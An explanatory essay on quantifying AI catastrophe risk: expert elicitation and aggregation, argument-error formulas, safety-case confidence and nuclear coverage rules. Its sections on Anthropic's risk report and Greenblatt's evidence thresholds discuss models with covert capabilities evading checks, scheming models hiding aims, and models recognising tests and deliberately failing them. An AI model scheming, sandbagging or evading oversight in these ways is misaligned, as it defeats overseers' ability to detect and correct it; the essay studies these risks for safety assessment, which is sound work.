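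*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume that risk factors are independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But ten factors have 45 pairs, and nobody has the data to estimate 45 correlations. The developer can instead run the simulation twice, once with independent factors and once with factors that rise and fall together, and publish both bounds. If the risk is acceptable in both cases, the exact correlations matter much less.

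### What the simulated range leaves out

The simulation gives a range for the average yearly loss, which doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a frequent nuisance. Kaplan and Garrick raised the same objection to multiplying probability by consequence. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they advise modelling those disasters separately. The curve they fit to quantities such as losses also has a fixed maximum, so no simulated attack can cause a larger loss.

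Nine scenarios also cover only some of what could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the total risk. Such figures can help rank threats but are less suited to showing that a system is safe. The 95% upper bound from one blackout scenario is not an upper bound on the risk of a blackout, because attackers may use a route that nobody modelled. The developer should name the scenario in the same sentence as the figure.

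Other simplifications raise the estimate. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, as if it had no safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. The fictional developer would need to add a factor for attackers getting past its filters, and give that factor its own range.

The method also needs a baseline above zero to scale up. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a power station, experts can't say how many times more often it will happen with AI. They have to estimate the new rate without a baseline, so their range should be much wider than for ransomware.

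A second model with a different structure can show how much the estimate depends on the first model's design. The workshop participants largely agreed that the field will need several models for each risk. If one model gives a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and another gives 1 in 20, the gap is a better guide to the developer's uncertainty than either model's own range. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the same few people built both from the same incident reports.

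### Asking experts for ranges

In the cyber study, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lay between those two. The probability is necessary because people mean different things by "plausible". One expert may give "5% to 40%" as an 80% range while another gives the same numbers as a 99% range, and an analyst can't combine the two without knowing these probabilities.

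"Best guess" is ambiguous too. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that experts tend to report the most likely value. For the developer's success rate, whose 95th percentile is ten times the median, the most likely value is only about a seventh of the median. An analyst who treated it as the median would set the whole range about seven times too low.

Asking for quantiles avoids this. The developer can ask for a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, then a value for 95%, and finally one for 50%. It should ask for the two ends first and separately, because people who have already named a central figure tend to stay too close to it.

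Experts also need to know which quantity they are estimating. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put the ransomware questions to panels of language models. The briefing for one question gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The researchers wanted an estimate of the payment when a victim does pay, but four of the five panellists in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Most of the gap between these panels and the human experts disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question.

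The best-known procedure for questioning a group is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer alone and give their reasons, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary, and everyone answers again. Three rounds typically take three or four months. The method can work on a large scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it to ask 272 experts from 37 countries how severe the harm from each type of AI risk would be over five years.

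Discussion between rounds helps clear up misunderstandings. In the malware pilot, one expert first put the chance of success for the easiest task at 75%, far above everyone else, and lowered it to 30% after talking to the group. But discussion can also make people agree without giving them better evidence. In one of the tests by Lorenz and Fritz, panellists based on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after reading a summary of each other's views. The human experts in the cyber study also moved towards their group's average.

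*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises the Delphi method for forcing agreement. This criticism applies less to the IDEA protocol, the version of Delphi that SaferAI used. Its discussion stage is meant to share evidence and remove ambiguity, and analysts then combine the experts' answers even if they still differ. With either method, a developer should keep the first-round answers and publish their spread alongside the spread of the final answers.

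Panels of language models are much cheaper than panels of human experts, but they are better at central estimates than at ranges. When Lorenz and Fritz had language model panels predict AI systems' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, the predictions correlated closely with the real scores (0.91 to 0.98 for the two most advanced models). But the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A developer could use such a panel to find badly worded questions before human experts see them, but shouldn't publish its ranges unadjusted.

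### Weighting experts by their record

Murray and colleagues had no correct answers to check their nine experts against, so they tested whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. People who know they hold an unusual view perhaps should do this. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The test gives some evidence of the experts' consistency but little of their accuracy, since all nine could be wrong.

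Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, checks experts' accuracy. Experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The developer might ask how many power companies reported break-ins last year and what share of BountyBench the next major model will solve. Each expert's performance on the seed questions determines how much weight their other answers get.

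Suppose two experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 20 seed questions. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true value should fall below the 5% quantile, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the 95% quantile. The first expert's counts are 1, 8, 9 and 2, and the second's are 4, 6, 5 and 5. In a statistical test, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance is 0.83 for the first expert and about 0.0009 for the second.

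The method multiplies this accuracy score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the second expert's informativeness score were twice as high, the first expert would get over 400 times as much weight. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 uses of Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance. Performance weights gave more accurate and more informative results overall than equal weights, while fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In an older comparison of 45 studies, Cooke's method did better than equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison favoured Cooke's method because it used the method's own score and the same questions that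 had set the weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested the method more fairly, on questions that had not been used to set the weights. In that test, a rival method was almost certainly better than equal weights, but had only about a two in three chance of being better than Cooke's.

The weights can still be unreliable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions make this worse because they provide less independent evidence. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

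It is also unclear whether people who predict AI benchmark scores well are any better at estimating the chance of an AI disaster that has never happened. Seed questions are probably more useful for identifying experts whose ranges are far too narrow than for ranking the rest. A developer with a small panel could give equal weight to everyone who meets a minimum standard, and publish the result with and without those who fail.

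### What averaging hides

In the malware pilot, five experts gave final estimates for a model able to solve the second-hardest task. Three of them, all in one discussion group, put the attackers' chance of success at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two in the other group both said 33%. The average of the five estimates is 48%, a figure that none of the experts gave.

The first group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second reasoned that real attacks are messier than competition puzzles, so solving the puzzles shows little. A reader who saw only "48%" wouldn't know that the groups disagreed. Murray and colleagues suggest that experiments comparing attackers with and without AI could narrow the gap.

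Combining ranges raises the same difficulty. Suppose one specialist has a median success rate of 1 in 10 million and is 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in a million. Another has a median of 1 in 100,000 and is 95% sure that it's below 1 in 10,000. The developer could average their quantiles on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 95% bound of 1 in 100,000. Or it could average their probabilities, with equal weight on each specialist's distribution. This method, called a linear pool, gives a 95% bound of about 6 in 100,000. It also implies a 25% chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 100,000, the 95% bound from the first method.

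Averaging quantiles gives a narrower range than a linear pool because it leaves out the spread that comes from experts disagreeing about the average (*Forecast combinations*, 2022). This can be an advantage, because a linear pool is too wide when every expert is well calibrated, according to *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023). It also warns that averaging quantiles can give a range that is too narrow when the experts' own ranges are too narrow. The linear pool is the better default for a safety claim, because experts are more often overconfident than underconfident and an upper bound that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The cyber study in effect used a linear pool, because each run of its simulation picked an expert at random.

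The developer should publish the pooled range and, next to it, each specialist's range with a sentence explaining the reasoning behind it. It can leave out their names. If there are too many specialists to list, it can group them by the assumption they disagree about, for example "six who think our test resembles a real network and three who don't", and give a range for each group.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

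A sceptic could accept all this and still say that a simulation based on nine people's guesses produces a guess. The arithmetic can also hide how weak the inputs are. Some workshop participants had this worry, and Jackson and colleagues note that a more detailed model can give "a false sense of accuracy" when data are poor.

The objection is correct about the inputs, but it applies equally to a verbal rating. Suppose the developer writes that the risk of a blackout is "low" and expects 10,000 serious attempts a year. It can't also believe that 1% of them will succeed, because that would mean 100 successful attacks a year. "Low" therefore depends on guesses about how many people will try and how often they will succeed, whether or not anyone wrote them down. If the developer publishes the guesses, a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

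This reply only works if the developer publishes its inputs. The developer should also round its results. The correlation alone can triple the answer, so the second digit in "a 95% upper bound of 0.17 attacks a year" is meaningless. It would be more honest to state the bound as "between one attack every six years and one every two".

Sometimes the range will be too wide to help the developer decide whether to release a model. If its specialists can only place the yearly risk somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000, the developer has learned that it had no basis for calling the risk "low".

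Reviewers can also compare risk estimates with later events. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly loss figures show no effect, someone should re-examine the estimates behind the prediction. They also hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, so that some of the factors can be tested before the harm occurs.

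## Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a developer uses its risk model to estimate a 0.1% chance of a major blackout in the coming year. The estimate is reliable only if the tests measured the right thing, the experts understood the questions and the code has no serious mistakes. The developer can't be certain of any of this, so it should estimate the chance that its argument is wrong and include that in its total risk estimate.

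### The formula

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) show how to allow for the chance that a safety argument is wrong. They considered disasters that scientists think are extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying humanity. They point out that if a report puts such a risk at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's own argument is sound. Readers want to know the probability of disaster whether or not the argument is sound.

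Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

$$P(X)=P(X \text{ and } A)+P(X \text{ and } \neg A)$$

Each part equals the risk in that case multiplied by the chance of the case:

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Say the developer is 95% sure that its argument is sound, and thinks the risk would be 10% if it weren't. The total is

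$$0.001\times 0.95+0.10\times 0.05=0.00595$$

or about 0.6%, six times the argument's own figure. More than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

The table keeps the 95% and the 10% fixed and changes only the risk that the argument arrives at.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.45% |
| 0.1% | 0.60% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% |
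| 1 in a million | 0.50% |

In the first row, the chance of error makes no difference. In the last row, it accounts for almost all of the total, and the developer would gain nothing by refining its calculation to get one in a billion. A very small stated risk therefore needs a very reliable argument. To keep the total at or below double the stated risk, the chance of error can be as high as 1% when the developer states 1 in 1,000, but only 1 in 100,000 when it states 1 in a million.

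Ord and colleagues' own example uses assumptions more favorable to the argument. They suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that the chance of a flaw in its argument is 1 in 1,000, and that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total risk is still just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A flaw in an argument can mean that the real risk is either higher or lower than estimated, as Ord and colleagues agree. But when the argument puts the risk close to zero, almost any guess about the risk if the argument is unsound raises the total, because the real risk can be only slightly lower than the estimate but could be much higher. When an argument concludes that catastrophe is nearly certain, almost any such guess lowers the total.

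The formula also limits how much confidence the developer can state in an upper bound. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the yearly rate is below 1 in 1,000 if the argument is sound, and 95% sure that the argument is sound. The argument then supports only $0.99\times 0.95$, or about 94%, confidence in the bound. To publish a 99% bound, the developer would have to raise the bound until it also covered most of the cases in which the argument is wrong.

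### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Nobody can measure the reliability of a new safety argument precisely. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting it into three questions, about the theory, the model and the calculations:

$$P(A)=P(T)\times P(M\mid T)\times P(C)$$

Here $T$ means that the background theory is adequate, $M$ that the model built on it is adequate, and $C$ that the calculations are correct. A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for its purpose. Newton's mechanics is wrong in places, but engineers can safely use it to design a bridge.

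For the fictional developer, the theory might be that performance on a test predicts performance in a real attack. The model includes the replica network and the assumption of 10,000 serious attempts a year. The calculations include the program that decided whether each attempt had succeeded. If the developer is 98%, 95% and 99% sure of the theory, model and calculations respectively, it is about 92% sure that the whole argument is sound. If the risk is 10% when the argument is unsound, the total risk rises from 0.6% to 0.9%.

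Evidence from other fields suggests that figures like these aren't too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower limit on the share of papers with serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill someone. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

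These rates are only a starting point. Most rounding errors don't overturn a paper's conclusion, but a company's safety argument about a new kind of system probably deserves less trust than a paper in a mature science. There is also an example from AI. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on filters that were off for some users. If only 1 in 1,000 such reports contained a serious flaw, the chance of finding one among the first five would be about 1 in 200. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it makes 1 in 1,000 look much too optimistic.

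The risk in the unsound case, $P(X\mid\neg A)$, is usually harder to estimate. A developer can start with what it would have believed if it had never seen the argument. If its specialists would have estimated about 10%, then 10% is a reasonable value, because a worthless argument gives them no reason to change their estimate. But the risk also depends on which flaw the argument has. A small error in the number of attackers might double the risk, while a test that the model recognised and deliberately failed could hide almost any risk. If the developer can name its most worrying flaws, it should estimate the probability of each flaw and the risk if that flaw is present, multiply the two, and add up the results.

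A second argument can help a lot if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Suppose the developer has two arguments, each with a 5% chance of being unsound, and either one, if sound, would show that the risk is 0.1%. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%, and the total risk falls from 0.6% to 0.12%. If the second has a 50% chance of being unsound when the first is, the total risk falls only to 0.35%. A second team's argument may add very little if it relies on the same replica network and grading program.

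### How Anthropic's argument fits together

The misalignment part of Anthropic's August 2026 report is explicit enough for a reader to trace how one mistake would affect the rest of the argument. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts on reasoning that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. The report divides it into three kinds: misalignment that the company already has reason to think exists; unknown, pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations; and unknown, context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in narrow conditions that training and testing could miss.

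For each kind, the report treats the risk as a product:

$$\text{risk}=\text{chance it occurs}\times\text{expected harm if it occurs}\times\text{share of harm not prevented}$$

It then argues in words that enough of the factors are small.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance it occurs | Expected harm | Will defences prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, as Anthropic has seen examples | "Low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
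| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No separate rating | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Combined with harm | "Low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Two more claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough routes to catastrophe (it lists eight). Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is small.

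Most of the cells in the table depend on Claim 1, though it has no cell of its own. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them undermine the company's checks without being detected. Much of the other evidence is that Anthropic looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it, which is reassuring only if the company would have found such behaviour had it been there. As the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company concedes that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The first limitation the company lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Similarly, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

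Anthropic did allow for error. According to thezvi, its claims implied that the covered risk was "very low", but the company raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain. Ord and colleagues recommend this correction, though Anthropic put no number on it. The correction may not have changed the overall result, since thezvi points out that Claim 8 rates one part of the risk as "low", so the total could hardly have been lower.

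### Why multiplying can mislead

When developers state two probabilities in vague words such as "unlikely", readers who multiply them can get very different answers. Multiplying exact numbers can also mislead if the probabilities depend on the same assumption.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's models have strong covert abilities. The invented figures below show how that could affect both the chance of severe, unnoticed misalignment and the chance that the defences fail to stop it.

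| | No strong covert abilities (90% likely) | Strong covert abilities (10% likely) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misalignment exists unnoticed | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Defences fail to stop it | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Both | 0.1% | 18% | 1.9% |

An assessor who multiplies the two averages, 2.9% and 18%, gets 0.5%. The correct figure is 1.9%, nearly four times as high, because misalignment and failed defences tend to occur together. About 95% of the risk comes from the column for the case the assessor considers unlikely.

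Adding more defences of the same type makes the error worse. Suppose three defences each fail 10% of the time in the first column and 90% in the second. Multiplying their average failure rates gives 0.017%, but the correct figure is about 1.5%, so the assessor would understate the risk by a factor of 86. The two extra defences seem very effective in this calculation, but they do almost nothing in the second column, where most of the risk lies.

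Anthropic's formula is still valid. thezvi calls it an accounting identity, meaning that it holds by definition if each factor is the right one. The last factor has to be the share of harm that defences would miss *given that* severe misalignment exists and has escaped notice. Using the share they miss in ordinary circumstances would understate the risk. Anthropic seems to have made some allowance for this, because it rates prevention as "likely" in two rows but only "somewhat likely" for unknown, pervasive misalignment. thezvi thinks even "somewhat likely" is too optimistic, since misalignment that pervasive would already have got past the company's checks.

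An assessor can avoid the problem by working down each column separately and averaging only at the end. This is the argument-error formula again, with Claim 1 as the assumption that might be false. The assessor has to estimate how likely Claim 1 is to be false and how bad things would be if it were, but doesn't have to estimate dozens of correlations. Anthropic didn't publish a number for either of the two estimates this method needs.

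### How strong the evidence has to be

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests for misalignment. Anthropic judges pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two of these lines alone, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two. Based on all four together, it judges pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Combining weak evidence into a strong conclusion is legitimate when the pieces are independent.

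Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has worked out how strong such evidence would need to be for much more capable systems that can outperform top human experts. He is concerned with scheming, in which a model hides its real aims so that it can pursue them later. He sees only about a 15% chance that favourable evidence will reduce his probability of scheming to around 3%. He would accept a total risk of roughly 0.25%.

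To get from one to the other, the developer can use Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

$$\frac{0.03}{0.97}\div\frac{0.0025}{0.9975}\approx 12$$

According to Greenblatt, the further evidence has to be about 13 times more likely if the model is safe than if it is scheming. For example, a test that every safe model passes would be strong enough only if a scheming model passed it no more than about one time in 13.

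Most tests are weaker than that. If a scheming model would pass half the time, a pass reduces the probability of scheming from 3% to about 1.5%. Passing four such tests would reduce it to 0.2% if the tests were independent. But if half of all scheming models can recognise all four tests and the other half can recognise none, a model that passes all four still has a 1.5% chance of scheming, the same as after the first test.

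The developer could also argue that restrictions on the model would prevent it from causing a catastrophe even if it were scheming. If there is a 3% chance of scheming, the restrictions would have to work about 11 times out of 12 to keep the risk at 0.25%. A tenfold reduction would fall short, leaving a risk of 0.3%, and Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that even this would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive.

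All of this depends on the starting figure, which is Greenblatt's own judgement. Someone who starts at 0.5% needs evidence that is only twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming, which one mediocre test would provide. Greenblatt expects estimates of this risk to keep depending heavily on what people believed beforehand, so assessors should publish their starting figure as well as their final one.

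### Confidence in a whole safety case

A full safety case can contain dozens of claims, and somebody has to decide how much doubt about each one matters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They used an existing template for an "inability" argument, which is an argument that a model is unable to cause harm. The template's main claim is that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It supports this with two further claims, that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

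They assessed the argument with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Assessors first check whether the logic is valid and whether the evidence supports each claim. Challengers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow. The developer has to answer each defeater or show that the doubt it leaves poses negligible risk. Finally, assessors give each claim at the bottom of the argument a probability and combine these probabilities step by step up to the main claim.

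Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. If $n$ claims must all be true and are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each claim:

$$\text{confidence}=c_1\times c_2\times\cdots\times c_n$$

The second way adds up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence:

$$\text{doubt}\le d_1+d_2+\cdots+d_n$$

This sum is an upper limit however the claims are related. If the claims tend to be false together, they are more likely to all be true than if they were independent. For backup defences, a tendency to fail together increases the risk, because trouble comes only if they all fail.

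Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small fragment of the argument with seven components. By either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component ($0.95^{1/7} \approx 1-0.05/7 \approx 0.993$). With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. A complete case with 50 such components would need 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95%.

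They doubt that anyone could be so sure of individual claims, especially claims about future events. An assessor who is 99.3% sure should be wrong about one claim in 140, and very few people have tested their judgement on enough similar claims to know whether they are that accurate. Numbers chosen by a developer's own staff are also hard for outsiders to reproduce. Barrett and colleagues therefore experimented with a Delphi process in which language models played all the experts. This makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect, but repeating it can't show whether the answers are right.

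Barrett and colleagues still found it useful to assign a probability to every claim, mainly because doing so can improve the safety case. The developer can see which doubts most reduce confidence in the conclusion. It may learn, for example, that its case depends heavily on one old test, even if nobody trusts the final percentage. Barrett and colleagues suggest choosing which defeaters to tackle first by how much they would lower confidence, whether they would break the logic, how likely they are to be valid and how much work they would take to resolve. They also recommend asking outsiders to attack the argument, much as a red team attacks a model's safeguards.

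They also compare a strong claim that deserves less confidence with a weaker claim that deserves more. The developer could argue that its model poses no cyber risk, or that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than a stated figure. An uncertainty range is much more useful for the second claim, because "no risk" is false whether the true risk is one in a trillion or one in ten. "We are 95% confident that there is no risk" therefore leaves the reader with no idea how large the risk could be if the claim is wrong.

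### When numbers help and when they don't

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either of the formulas that Barrett and colleagues used, except in particular circumstances. Both formulas give lower confidence as an argument gets taller, and neither depends much on how the argument works. For example, a developer might use both testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) to show that a program is free of a certain fault. If either method would be enough and each deserves 90% confidence, then using both gives 99% confidence if their errors are independent, and still gives 90% if the errors always occur together. But the product formula gives 81%, so adding the second method appears to weaken the case.

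Under their new method, an assessor therefore works out why an argument has several supporting claims before combining them. Claims that cover the same concern in different ways can raise confidence, whereas a chain of claims that must all hold will lower it. This makes Barrett and colleagues' result weaker evidence about safety cases in general, and they had themselves suggested that more varied arguments might do better. But the result still applies to the seven-part fragment, because all of its components have to be true.

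Bloomfield and Rushby think probabilities help most when different parts of a system pose different levels of risk. Aviation standards, for instance, require much more rigorous work on software that could crash an aircraft than on other software. Probabilities can help engineers decide where less evidence is enough, compare two arguments, or see how much the conclusion depends on one claim. But they can't replace checking the logic, which Bloomfield and Rushby insist on doing first.

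Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. Stating the chance as a number would have helped. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had serious worries about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. The managers needed to pay more attention to the engineers' worries, even though they had no number attached.

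Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, the best-known critics of numerical confidence in safety cases, constructed counterexamples in which published formulas give implausible answers. A formula can look sensible on the example its inventor chose and still give a badly wrong answer on another. Suppose a formula averages the confidence in each claim, and a case has ten essential claims, nine of which deserve 99% confidence while the tenth has no support. The formula gives 89%, even though the case has failed.

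Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method isn't vulnerable to these counterexamples, partly because assessors check the logic before calculating anything. A case with an unsupported essential claim should therefore never reach the calculation. This is a good answer to the averaging example, but a formula can avoid the known counterexamples and still be inaccurate. To test its accuracy, someone would have to apply it to many old safety cases and count how often the claims it rated at 95% turned out to be true.

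Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which applies however good the formula is. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision that a company has already made. They also criticise the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it supports the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. An assessor could still write "99.3%" beside the claim, which would hide the missing step in the reasoning.

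Greenblatt goes further. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they damage people's judgement) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant for collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They are probably right about the method as engineers intended it, but Greenblatt is more worried about companies that are under pressure to release a model and would find a single high confidence figure very convenient.

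The argument-error formula shows a practical reason to start a safety case early, as Feakins and colleagues advise. A developer that starts just before release can do little except try to become more confident in its argument. One that starts earlier can also reduce the risk that would remain if the argument were wrong, for example by training the model in a way that teaches it less about attacking power networks. If this cut that risk from 10% to 1%, the fictional developer's total risk would fall from 0.6% to about 0.15%, with the same 5% chance that its argument is wrong.

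## Choosing the coverage level

The fictional developer's draft statement begins "We are ____% sure", and the bound that follows depends on the number in the blank. From the same 1,000 failed attempts, the developer can be 80% sure that the success rate is below 1.6 in 1,000, or 99% sure that it is below 4.6 in 1,000. Other industries have standard levels, most commonly 95%, but they often chose them by convention, and the same figure can mean different things in different fields.

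### The 95/95 rule in nuclear safety

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear plant, the reactor can lose its cooling water. Operators have to show beforehand that the emergency cooling system would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below about 1,200°C. The US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations requires a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within this and related limits, but doesn't specify how high. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators that it would accept 95%, a level it chose "primarily for consistency with standard engineering practice" and didn't derive from how bad an accident would be.

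Engineers estimate the peak temperature with a computer simulation. They don't know every input exactly, so they run it many times with randomly chosen plausible values. Wilks's formula, which uses the same reasoning as the bound for a series of clean attempts, tells them how many runs they need. To be sure, at confidence level $\beta$, that the highest of $n$ random runs is at least as hot as a share $\gamma$ of all possible runs, they need

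$$1-\gamma^n\ge\beta$$

With coverage and confidence both set at 95%, the engineers need 59 runs, because $0.95^{59}=0.0485$ is below 0.05 and $0.95^{58}=0.051$ is not. If the hottest of the 59 is below the limit, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs would be too. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) gives stricter requirements of 299 runs to cover 99% of cases with 95% confidence, and 459 to cover 99% with 99% confidence.

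The formula works for any shape of distribution, provided the runs are random and independent. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the formula's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

Some nuclear engineers think the rule is too lax. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, simulated one set of 58 runs and then 1,000 more sets. In 224 of the later sets, the highest value exceeded the first set's highest. That share was low because the first set happened to contain an unusually high value. On average, half of all repeats would exceed the original, because the overall maximum is equally likely to fall in either of two sets. An operator can therefore pass with one set of runs and fail with the next, and Pál and Makai concluded that a larger safety margin is needed.

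Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, make the opposite complaint, that 59 runs tend to give a value substantially above the true 95th percentile. Both complaints are fair, because the highest of 59 runs varies a lot from one set to the next and on average exceeds 98.3% of possible runs. Engineers can reduce both problems by doing more runs and using a lower-ranked result, such as the second highest of 93, which also satisfies the 95/95 rule.

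No version of the rule guards against rare violations. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes an imaginary device that seriously exceeds its limit in one state out of 100. A set of 59 random runs would miss every such state 55% of the time, since $0.99^{59}=0.55$. With 459 runs, the chance of missing them all falls to 1%.

The 95/95 rule would give an AI developer far less protection than it gives a nuclear operator. The nuclear calculation assumes that a pipe has already broken. If large breaks happened once in 100,000 years of operation, and 5% of them overheated the fuel, the fuel would overheat once in 2 million years. The fictional developer expects 10,000 serious attempts in its first year. If 59 test attempts all failed, it could be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 5%, which would still allow up to 500 successful attacks that year.

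### Comparing the mean with a limit

The NRC uses a different summary when an operator wants to change how a plant is built or run. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, which dates in its current form from 2018, limits how often an accident would damage the reactor core:

- If a change adds less than 1 in a million per year, the agency will generally consider it.
- If it adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator must also show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000.
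- If it adds more than 1 in 100,000, the agency wouldn't normally consider it.

The operator compares the mean of its estimate with these limits, because the agency intended them for means. To get the mean, analysts put a probability distribution on each uncertain input, such as how often a pump fails, and carry those distributions through the calculation. Multiplying the average failure rates of identical parts would understate the chance that they fail together, as it would for defences that share a weakness.

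The mean covers only the uncertainty that analysts put into the model. The agency's companion guide, NUREG-1855, explains how to handle the rest. If experts disagree about how to model something, the operator repeats the calculation with other reasonable assumptions and checks whether the decision would change. If the model leaves out a known hazard, such as flooding, the operator can add a deliberately pessimistic estimate for it. The NRC relies on safety margins, backup defences and monitoring to protect against hazards that nobody has thought of.

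Nuclear engineers use upper bounds for some quantities and means for others. *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment* (Glaeser, 2010) recommends measuring the margin to a temperature limit from the upper end of the uncertainty range. Limits on core damage frequency, however, are designed to be compared with means. AI developers that publish a limit rarely say whether readers should compare it with the upper bound or the mean.

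### Measurement, pollution and aviation

Laboratories commonly report about 95% coverage. The international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* tells them to multiply the standard uncertainty, which works like a standard deviation, by a coverage factor that is usually between 2 and 3. A factor of 2 gives about 95% if the errors follow a bell curve. A shared convention makes results from different laboratories easy to compare, but it doesn't establish how cautious a safety decision should be.

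For polluted sites, the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends considering risks between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, starting with the 95th. These percentiles usually describe differences between people. At the 95th percentile, one person in 20 faces a higher risk, for example because they eat more fish from a contaminated river. An assessor could know the risk at that percentile almost exactly or hardly at all, so readers can't tell from "95th percentile" how sure the assessor is.

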